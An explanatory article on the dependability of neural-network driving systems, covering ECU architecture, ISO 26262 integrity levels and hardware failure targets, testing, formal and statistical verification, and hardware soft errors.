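# Dependability of cars and embedded systems that rely on neural networks: assurance from hardware to vehicle, before and after release

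## What does dependability mean in a car that drives by neural network?

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also calls a system dependable if it keeps the frequency and severity of its failures within acceptable limits. This second definition is easier to check. Broadly, dependability includes reliability, safety and security.

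A modern car contains many embedded systems, which are computers built into a larger machine to do a particular job. Most of them run code that programmers wrote rule by rule. Cars with automated driving or driver assistance also run neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using example data. A part of the system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned component. The car's computers must run these networks within fixed time limits and on limited electrical power, and a wrong output can injure or kill someone.

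### One camera frame, from shutter to steering

*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) divides automated driving into six steps: raw data processing, perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda, describes a production driving computer in enough detail to follow a single image through most of these steps.

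The computer is an electronic control unit (ECU), the car industry's name for a computer inside a vehicle. It has four large chips. Two are general-purpose, and each has an eight-core processor (CPU), a neural processing unit (NPU) and 24 GB of memory shared by the CPU and NPU. An NPU speeds up the long runs of multiplication and addition that make up a neural network; other designs use a graphics processor (GPU) for this. The other two chips only run neural networks. Each general-purpose chip runs more than 50 software components at once under QNX, a real-time operating system, which lets engineers predict when tasks will start and finish.

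The front camera captures the frame. Cameras deliver an image every 33 milliseconds, and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds. The main processing chain starts a new cycle every 100 milliseconds. The data carry a tag with the exposure time, so that later steps can combine information about the same instant. A network on the NPU extracts features from each camera's image, places them in a common view from above, and merges them with lidar and radar data. Software on the CPU tracks the resulting objects and lanes from frame to frame. Separately, a component on the second general-purpose chip recognises road signs and sends the result over Ethernet, and the merging software adjusts it to the frame's exposure time.

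Localisation works out where the car is. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) presents Autoware, an open-source driving system with a typical arrangement, as a graph in which localisation and perception run in parallel and both feed into planning. Localisation matches lidar scans and combines the result with motion data, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds. Perception runs on a GPU every 100 milliseconds.

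Prediction estimates where pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles will go next. Saito and colleagues list no separate predictor among their main components, and their planner is a neural network. After some post-processing, its output is a trajectory of 50 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next five seconds. A motion controller converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. The chain takes 296 milliseconds on average from shutter to planner output, within a design budget of 350. A car at 100 km/h travels about eight metres in that time, and the motion controller adds further delay.

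Some designs replace the separate steps with *end-to-end* driving. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as using one network to turn raw sensor data into control commands. Saito and colleagues' computer runs a version of this beside the modular chain, with a path directly from the perception network to a trajectory. The car normally follows the end-to-end trajectory, and the modular one serves as a check on the route and the traffic rules. The two can differ considerably. In one recorded drive, the modular trajectory continued straight while the end-to-end trajectory slowed and turned right. But both depend on the same perception network, so an error there can affect both. Carmakers keep the modular chain partly because of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle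 electronics. Its processes assume that engineers can divide a system into parts and verify the requirements for each.

Engineers can describe and protect such a system at several layers. The hardware layer includes the chips, memory and wiring. System software includes the operating system and the middleware that carries messages. The application layer holds perception, planning and the other driving functions. The top layer is the whole vehicle, moving among other road users.

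### Reliability, safety and security

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, so unauthorised people cannot obtain protected information or alter the system, and authorised users get the service when they need it. A system can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a car that will not start is unreliable but safe while it stands in the driveway.

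Safety and security can also conflict. An attacker who gets onto the in-vehicle network could send a false braking command, so security engineers want every message between control units to carry a cryptographic code that proves its origin. Computing and checking these codes takes processor time. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that on a small control unit, strong cryptography applied without regard to timing can overload the processor and cause missed deadlines. A genuine braking command may then arrive too late. Removing the codes would fix the timing but let an attacker send false commands again. Engineers therefore have to choose the strength of the protection and the message schedule together.

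### From a flipped bit to a collision

In dependability engineering, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is wrong service that others can observe.

Suppose a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip in the driving computer and turns a stored 0 into a 1. The flipped bit is the fault. It belongs to a weight of the perception network, and the weight's wrong value is the error. The network processes the next frame with this weight, and its list of objects omits a pedestrian who is plainly visible in the frame. Perception has now failed, because it has delivered a wrong output to the planner. For the vehicle as a whole, this is still only an internal error. The planner then computes a path through the pedestrian's position, the car follows it, and the resulting collision is the vehicle's failure.

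Most flipped bits never get that far. A flip in data that the program will not read again has no effect. A flip in a weight may also hardly matter, depending on which bit flips. If a network stores the weight 0.05 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in ten million, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 10³⁷. Even if a weight is badly wrong, the network may still detect the pedestrian, or another sensor may prevent the crash. A production driver-assistance system has over 53 billion possible locations for a double bit flip, according to *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026), and random sampling rarely finds the ones that change how the car drives.

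Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024), in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, sort hardware faults by how long they last. Transient faults disappear, intermittent ones come and go, and permanent ones stay until someone repairs or replaces the part. The particle strike causes a soft error, meaning it does no lasting damage to the chip, but the network uses the wrong weight on every frame until something rewrites it. The survey also separates faults that crash or freeze a program from silent data corruption, where the program carries on and delivers a wrong result. Silent corruption is harder to notice than a crash, because an object list that is missing the pedestrian looks like any other object list.

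### Three causes of harm

The network could miss the same pedestrian with every bit in its proper place.

Broken hardware and faulty code form one group of causes, which the standards call malfunctions. Texas Instruments (2020) divides hardware faults into random ones, which arise because all electronics eventually fail, and systematic ones, which come from inadequate design, development or manufacturing. Programming mistakes are also systematic, as is the company's example of a car specified with square wheels.

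A *functional insufficiency* is a limit of the design or its specification that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. For example, a network may miss a person in dark clothing at dusk because its training data contained few such people, even though the chip computed exactly what the weights prescribe. The idea is not new. Avižienis and colleagues already counted it as a service failure when a system meets a specification that does not adequately describe its function.

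In an attack, a person causes the miss on purpose, for example by tampering with what the camera captures or with the software that processes it. Ranjbar and colleagues cite a remote attack in which researchers gained control of critical functions in an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee. An external attack also requires a weakness in the system, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, so an attacker may well exploit an existing programming mistake or functional insufficiency.

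The cause matters because the remedies have little in common. Memory that corrects flipped bits doesn't help a network trained on too few pictures taken at dusk. Separate standards cover the causes too, with ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. The hardware part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems.

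### What a learned component changes

Conventional safety engineering depends on people being able to write down what a part should do and then check that it does it. For a braking routine that receives an object's distance and closing speed, engineers can state the requirement, trace it to particular lines of code and have a colleague read them. Engineers use a neural network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write a rule that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. A set of labelled examples replaces the missing specification, and the component can be no better than those examples allow. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that rare failures and unsafe situations are underrepresented in the data, that biases in a dataset can lead to unsafe misclassifications, and that performance may drop in conditions the training did not include.

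Reading the program does not help much either, because a network's code is mostly generic arithmetic. The network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, and a reviewer cannot check any individual weight against a requirement.

Ranjbar and colleagues also call learned components inherently non-deterministic, which is slightly imprecise. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware, but engineers cannot foresee its output for an input that nobody has tried. A misperception is closer to a systematic fault than to a random one, because the same image will produce the same error again. Texas Instruments says a rigorous development process can manage systematic faults and sometimes eliminate them. But a network has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining that fixes one case can make another worse.

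### Before release and on the road

Design-time assurance is the analysis, testing and, where possible, proof that engineers use before release to establish that the system will behave acceptably. Run-time assurance consists of mechanisms that check the system while the car drives and respond when something goes wrong.

Design-time work alone cannot make a car dependable, because engineers cannot analyse every situation in advance. It can also be wasteful, because a computer sized for the worst case has capacity that it hardly ever uses. Both problems affect timing, since the running time of driving software depends on how many objects are in view, how dense the lidar data are and what else is using the chip. Yano and Azumi argue that a single worst-case figure is therefore far too pessimistic, while the longest time measured in tests plus a margin may still be too short. They conclude that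 engineers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. Autoware keeps copies of some functions, partly on a separate control unit, so that the car can still make an emergency stop.

Ranjbar and colleagues argue that letting each team protect its own layer, though the simplest way to organise the work, takes too much power, chip area and time for most embedded systems. A hardware designer who has no information about the software must treat every flipped bit as dangerous and protect against all of them. A software designer who cannot count on the hardware runs important tasks twice. The car then has two sets of protection against the same faults, many of which would never have changed its behaviour. They propose a *cross-layer* design instead, which spreads the work so that hardware need not catch faults that software can handle with fewer resources.

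That makes design harder, because engineers have to choose a mechanism and its settings for every layer together. Ten options on each of three layers already give 1,000 combinations. Ranjbar and colleagues do not quantify the saving, and it depends on knowing which faults the upper layers absorb, which is hard to establish for a large network. Yano and Azumi's survey of timing research still supports their approach. It found that each effort strengthened one layer, and that no combination of these efforts yet gives a system whose overall safety anyone can fully guarantee.

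### How a hazard gets its integrity level

Not every function deserves the same effort. Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest to D for the highest, which determines how strictly they have to control it. They rate three things:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
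- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and expresses how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C1, simple to control, to C3, difficult or impossible to control, and concerns the ability of the driver or others to avoid the harm.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reproduces the standard's look-up table. The rating in the table depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10, which only one of the 36 combinations reaches, gives ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

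Their study applies the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car drifts off the road. On a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h, the car may hit a rigid obstacle (S3), and cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions (E4). If the driver is not paying attention, the situation is close to uncontrollable (C3), and the hazard is rated ASIL D. If the system keeps the driver engaged, the same hazard is rated only ASIL B.

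So the rating depends heavily on an assumption about how drivers will react. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for cars that need no driver, and chose C3 throughout. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, had already concluded that exposure and controllability ratings needed better experimental data, and suggested that severity alone could measure the risk of software, as it does in aviation.

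### What the hardware targets count

The level also sets numerical targets for hardware. The main one limits how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal, which is the top-level requirement to prevent a given hazard. This rate is measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

Ranjbar and colleagues print a table of hourly failure rates for the four levels and attribute it to ISO 26262, but two of the values do not match the standard. Texas Instruments gives the targets as 10 FIT for D and 100 FIT for both C and B, with no entry for A. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same targets, as does the chipmaker Infineon, which lists them as hourly rates. According to the ISO text, the requirement applies to C and D, is only a recommendation for B, and does not apply to A.

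| Level | ISO 26262-5, random hardware failures per hour | Table in Ranjbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) | 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT), recommended | 10⁻⁶ |
| A | no target | 10⁻⁵ |

The table is therefore ten times too lenient for B and supplies a number for A that the standard does not contain.

Two further targets concern how well the design handles faults. For ASIL D, at least 99% of the relevant fault rate must come from faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own, either by their nature or because a safety mechanism covers them. At least 90% must come from faults that pose no danger of going unnoticed until a second fault occurs. The targets are 97% and 80% for ASIL C, and 90% and 60% for ASIL B.

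Ten FIT is a demanding limit, equal to about one such failure every 100 days across a million cars that each drive an hour a day. All the hardware behind a safety goal has to share that allowance. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) allocates it by chip area and assigns a small neural accelerator between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT, depending on the accelerator's size. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warns that many of the standard's detailed hardware analyses become very burdensome or even impossible for the far more powerful computers of automated vehicles.

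These targets cover random hardware failures, not how often a network misperceives. They exclude systematic failures, which, as *SISSA* (2024) notes with reference to ISO 26262, are hard to express as probabilities. A detector running on flawless chips could miss one pedestrian in a hundred without adding to the FIT count. Replacing the network with a worse-trained one of the same size would hardly change the computer's hardware figure.

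## What can be shown about a learned component before it is used?

Before release, engineers can test a neural network on examples, prove that its outputs stay within limits for a whole set of inputs, or measure its errors and calculate a bound that holds with a stated probability. Testing works for networks of any size but covers only the cases tried. A proof covers every input in a defined set, but tools can still handle only sets that are small compared with the range of images a car's camera may record. Statistical bounds also work for large networks, provided that driving conditions resemble the data used to calculate the bounds.

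### Testing across the operational design domain

A test plan starts from the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Engineers split this domain into dimensions such as road type, lighting, rain and the kinds of road user present, and check that the tests include every value and the important combinations. Even a coarse split into six dimensions with five values each gives 15,625 combinations, and one test of "wet urban road at dusk with cyclists" is weak evidence about how the system will handle other scenes that fit the description.

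Gaps in coverage matter because accuracy can drop a lot when conditions change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes traffic-sign networks that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on German signs. One recognised 96.5% of German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed every type of sign without a German counterpart.

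Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the network. In ordinary software testing, engineers count how many lines of code the tests have run. The equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this helps much because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning. They also report only a weak correlation between such measures and actual defects, so raising coverage may not uncover more faults.

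Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare hazards, and its definition shows why. Bensalem and colleagues write the error of a network N as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where f(x) is the correct answer for input x, the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in operation. An input that hardly ever comes up adds hardly anything to the sum, and a missed child counts the same as a missed traffic cone. Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 test images show a person in a wheelchair crossing at dusk. A network that misses all 20 and gets everything else right is 99.98% accurate.

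Average accuracy can also make a network look more dangerous than it is. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects them in the next, the car loses only a fraction of a second. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) argues that analysis of the whole system can disregard occasional misclassifications because the physical world changes smoothly. A network that misses the same pedestrian for two seconds running can be more dangerous, even if its average accuracy is higher.

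Scenario tests target rare hazards directly. Engineers pick a dangerous situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and run it many times with different speeds, positions and lighting, mostly in simulation. This lets them add fog whenever they need it and test crashes without hurting anyone. But a simulated image that looks real to a person may still differ from a real one in ways that affect a network, so Bensalem and colleagues want a rigorous argument that the gap between synthetic and real data is closed.

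### The rule of three

Suppose that a car drives for n hours without a failure. If the probability of failure in each hour is p and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small p, the solution is very close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

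ISO 26262's ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is a convenient benchmark, although the standard applies it only to random hardware failures. To show with 95% confidence that a car's perception fails dangerously no more often than that, engineers would need 300 million hours of driving without such a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the engineers would need about 474 million hours in total.

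Even then the result depends on several assumptions. The test hours must be independent, which a thousand hours on the same stretch of motorway are not. The test conditions must match those of later use, the failure rate must stay constant, and someone must notice every failure. The software must also stay the same. A retrained network is a new component, so strictly speaking the count of hours restarts at zero, and a manufacturer that releases a new network every few months would never complete it. Miles driven on public roads after release add to the evidence only under the same assumptions.

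Scenario tests can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose that a child steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 hours of driving. To keep such collisions below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without a failure are enough to show this, but engineers must know how often the situation occurs, and the runs must vary as real encounters do. The calculation also covers only one hazard, while the total risk includes every other dangerous situation, including those that nobody listed.

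### Enclosing a network's outputs

Formal verification examines a set of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. An engineer specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output, and a tool tries to prove that the condition holds for all inputs within those ranges.

The simplest method computes an interval of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Both neurons use the ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' values. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an output range of 0 to 2. The output actually equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The upper bound is too high because the method does not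 account for the two neurons never being positive at the same time.

The enclosure is still *sound*, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove a requirement that the output stay below 1.5. The tool therefore splits the input range at zero. For negative x, the first neuron is always 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. For positive x, the second neuron is always 0 and the output has the same bounds. Both halves meet the requirement, which completes the proof.

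Practical tools use tighter shapes than intervals, but they face the same trade-off between speed and precision, because every ReLU whose input may have either sign can double the number of cases. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared two methods on 45 small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The approximate method took 52 seconds and proved a safety property for 29 of the networks. The exact method took 1,371 seconds and determined whether the property held for each of the 45.

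An annual competition gives a good picture of what such tools attempt. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 groups of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 groups, containing 3,618 problems. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns, which is sensible because a verifier with a bug can certify a dangerous network.

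The following selection from Ladner and colleagues shows what the tools try to prove. They do not always succeed within the time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone controller | 275 | The controller stabilises the drone from a given region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice stays within limits for ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
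| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same if pixel values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | The estimated distance to the vehicle ahead stays close to the true one |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The number of parameters is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for simple architectures and small changes to the image. Transformers, a type of network common in recent vision systems, remain hard to verify. That benchmark uses transformers cut down to two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

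A bigger problem is that the properties that can be proved are narrow. A proof that a label survives tiny pixel changes covers only one image and its near-copies. It does not cover even ordinary changes to the same scene. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight turn of the camera can alter every pixel, and that a pixel-by-pixel limit wide enough to allow for this would be useless. Engineers would like to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but they can't because they have no pixel-level definition of a pedestrian.

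The distance-estimation problem in the table comes closer to a useful requirement. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The tool can then check a range of distances and scene variations instead of a range of pixel values. But the proof covers only generated images, so it applies to the road only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

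Rounding also complicates verification, because many methods assume exact arithmetic but real computers round. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting a counterexample, an input meant to show that a property fails, even if it missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. But this changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet the stated limits exactly. They kept a small tolerance for the network's output, which can differ slightly between implementations, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. They also specified a reference program to make the results reproducible, but acknowledge that this does not settle borderline cases in general. A car's neural processor is another implementation,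 often with coarser rounding, so a proof needs either some margin or a model of the arithmetic the car uses.

### Reachable sets

Whether a perception error matters depends on what the car does next. To find out, engineers have to analyse the *closed loop*, in which the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change its next inputs. They describe the motion as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where x(k) is the vehicle's state at step k, such as its position and speed, u(k) is the control command, and w(k) is a disturbance, such as varying grip. The controller does not know the true state. It works from an estimate, x(k) + v(k), where v(k) is the perception error, and the analysis assumes that this error never exceeds some bound b.

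The tool starts with the set of all possible initial states. It computes every state the car could be in one step later, for any error and disturbance within the given bounds, then repeats the calculation from each new set. The results are called reachable sets. If none of them contains a collision, the car is safe over the period analysed, as long as the bounds hold.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at 20 metres per second, starting 60 to 62 metres away. The controller reads the estimated distance ten times a second and brakes fully once the estimate falls below 40 metres. The estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres. The car slows down at 6 to 8 metres per second squared, depending on grip.

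At first the whole set moves 2 metres closer at each step. After ten steps it runs from 40 to 42 metres, and the estimate may be anywhere between 38 and 44. The car may or may not be braking already, so the tool has to follow both branches. In the worst case the true distance is 38 metres and the estimate is exactly 40, so the car travels another 2 metres before the next reading. Braking therefore starts between 36 and 42 metres from the truck. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 25 to 33.3 metres. The car stops between 2.7 and 17 metres short of the truck, so the proof succeeds.

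With an error of up to 5 metres, braking might start only 33 metres away, and the proof fails. The largest error the system can tolerate is just under 4.7 metres. This limit is the most useful result because it turns "do not hit the truck" into a figure that the perception team can check. The example leaves out processing delay. In a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would travel another 6 metres and use up the margin, so engineers can also use reachable sets to decide how large and slow a network may be.

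Tran and colleagues applied the method to a learned cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons each. In their scenario, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the controller must keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. Using a linear model of the two cars, they proved that it does so when the car ahead starts at 27 to 30 metres per second, and found violations between 24 and 27. When they added a small friction term to the model, the tool found violations at every speed they tried, including those covered by the earlier proof. They had trained the controller on the frictionless model. The original proof was correct for that model, but it does not cover real cars, which have friction.

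Progress has been slower on closed loops than on single networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition in which four tools tackled 12 problems. The cruise controller in one problem still has five layers of 20 neurons, and the organisers say that very large networks remain a challenge. One reason is that any overestimate of one reachable set carries over to the next, so small imprecisions grow.

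These controllers receive a few numbers, such as distance and relative speed. Adding a camera makes the analysis much harder, because the tool also has to work out which images the camera might produce. Estornell and colleagues did this for three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by rotating and shifting the parts of a drawn scene. With images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the possible images took up to 26 seconds per step, and the reachable sets became looser over time. Their method needs a scene that separates neatly into known objects. They say that using it in the real world would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

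Another option is to replace the camera and its network with a simple model in the proof. Hsieh and colleagues did this for a lane-keeping system, using a model that gives, for each true position, a set of estimates the network might produce. They made these sets as large as they could while still proving that the car stays in its lane, and checked the result with a program-analysis tool. They measured rather than proved how well the real network fits the model, by running it in a simulator and counting how often its estimates fell inside the sets. The match exceeded 90% under favourable conditions, but was poor in some parts of the state space.

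### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this kind of measurement into an error bound that holds with a known probability. Engineers run the network on N calibration cases for which they know the right answer, record the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They use the error at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound, where α is the accepted probability that a new error will be larger. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

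If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the chosen error. Engineers don't need to know anything about the network or how its errors are distributed, but the cases must be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order, new case included, would not change the probabilities.

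Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, because an error in one frame often persists in the next. The usual solution is to treat a whole drive as one case and require bounds that hold throughout it. Splitting α evenly across the time steps achieves this, but an α of 5% split over 50 steps leaves only 0.1% for each, which makes the bounds very loose.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues make the bounds depend on the vehicle's state instead, because perception may be accurate on a straight and poor near a corner, regardless of the time. They divide the possible states into regions and record the largest error in each region for every calibration run. Each region gets its own conformal bound and a share of α. The shares add up to α, so the probability that any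 bound fails during a run is at most α. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries and the shares. A reachability tool then uses the bound for whichever region the vehicle is in, and the resulting sets contain the entire run with a probability of at least 1 − α.

They tried this with α = 5% on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from images. The second is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. For each system, they used 2,000 runs for calibration and another 2,000 for testing, and compared their bounds with those from an existing method that varies the bound over time.

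| System and type of bound | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by state (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, by state (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, the sets shrank by a fifth but took about five times as much computing time. On the racing car, their area shrank by only half a percent, although the guaranteed distance from the wall grew by about a centimetre, to 21 centimetres.

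A 95% guarantee is weak by the standards of vehicle safety. The racing run lasts five seconds, and a 5% chance of leaving the bounds every five seconds would mean an average of 36 departures an hour. Leaving the bounds is not the same as crashing, but the proof no longer applies when it happens. A much smaller α requires much more data. The method gives a finite bound only if N + 1 is at least 1/α, so an α of 10⁻⁸ would take about 100 million calibration runs. Conformal prediction handles everyday errors well, but for very rare ones it needs about as much data as the rule of three.

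### When the road differs from the calibration data

Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor visibility, which was absent from the network's training data. They used blurred images for both calibration and testing, so the bounds already allowed for the blur. This is good evidence that calibration can compensate for a mismatch between training and use, but the experiment did not test conditions that change after calibration.

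Suppose that the errors in dry weather follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the 95% bound is 1.96 standard deviations. If rain doubles the standard deviation, the same bound covers only 67% of the errors in the rain. If it rains for a tenth of the driving time, overall coverage is still 92%, so an engineer who looks only at the average may not notice that about a third of the estimates made in the rain are outside the bound.

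The method gives no warning when this happens, so the car needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs while it drives. Engineers can also calibrate separately for rain, but only if they have thought of rain and collected enough data in it.

A new controller can invalidate the bounds too, even if the network and the weather stay the same. Geng and colleagues collected their runs with the same controller they wanted to verify. A different controller would take the car through different positions, so the network would receive different inputs. A software update to the planner may therefore require recalibrating perception.

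### Is a provable guarantee achievable?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that learned components need. They support a probabilistic view of safety, in which a complex system with learned components has no sharp boundary to its capabilities, and engineers describe its safety with probabilities estimated from data. They contrast this with a binary view, in which engineers work out exactly where the system's capabilities end and can then operate it with confidence inside that boundary.

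It is hard to show before use that a neural network is free of faults. A conventional program can be simple and well specified enough that engineers may reasonably hope it has none, but failures of neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to hope that. The environment is open, so no specification covers everything that might appear in front of the camera. Verification tools are also limited, since they can handle either too few neurons or too few varying inputs.

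The last of these reasons has weakened. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that calculate approximate bounds at about 10,000 neurons, but the largest network in the 2026 competition has millions. Tran and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that their tool could analyse networks of that size.

The point about the environment is much harder to answer, because all of these guarantees are conditional and someone still has to show that the condition holds on the road. A defender of the binary view could reply that nobody has to prove that a network perceives the world correctly, only that its error stays below a limit, as in the braking example. Engineers can derive that limit from a requirement on the vehicle that everyone understands. Hsieh and colleagues take this route, and the cruise-control proofs show that a deterministic guarantee is possible for a small controller.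 When a controller receives a distance and a speed, physical limits on those inputs make it realistic to show that the condition holds. For a camera network, the only evidence that the error stays below the limit comes from data, so the final claim cannot be more certain than the statistics.

The probabilistic view does not escape the problem either. Bensalem and colleagues aim for a guarantee of the form

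P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is a small error rate and δ is the risk that the data were misleading. Both figures refer to the inputs that the car will meet in operation, and engineers know these only from samples. If the samples are unrepresentative, the guarantee fails in the same way as a conformal bound in the rain. The proposal is also unfinished, since its authors leave the derivation that would combine its parts to future work.

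On present evidence, engineers can prove a good deal about small controllers in a well-understood model, while claims about camera perception remain statistical and depend on conditions that may change. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want to pair the network with a run-time monitor, which accepts an input only if it resembles cases that the network has handled well. Choosing how strict to make the monitor is difficult because, as they point out, one that rejected every input would make the network safe but useless.

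## What happens when the hardware under a neural network fails?

The tests and proofs described so far assume that the chip carries out the network's calculations without error, but occasionally it doesn't. Most hardware faults in a driving computer have no visible effect on the car, but a few badly placed ones can make it leave its lane within seconds. Engineers measure how often faults occur by putting chips in particle beams. They find out which faults matter through *fault injection*, deliberately introducing faults in a test and observing the effects.

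### Soft errors, permanent faults and ageing

Cosmic radiation sends about 13 high-energy neutrons per hour through each square centimetre of a chip at sea level. Nearly all pass through harmlessly. If one hits an atomic nucleus in the silicon, the collision releases electric charge, which may flip a bit in memory. The charge may also cause a brief current pulse in a logic circuit, which matters only if a storage element captures it. A low supply voltage makes flips more likely because less charge separates a 0 from a 1. These errors are called soft because the circuit works normally afterwards.

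A bit flip in a weight persists from frame to frame because the computer loads the weights into memory once and afterwards only reads them. A flip in an intermediate result usually affects only one frame, because the next frame's calculation overwrites it.

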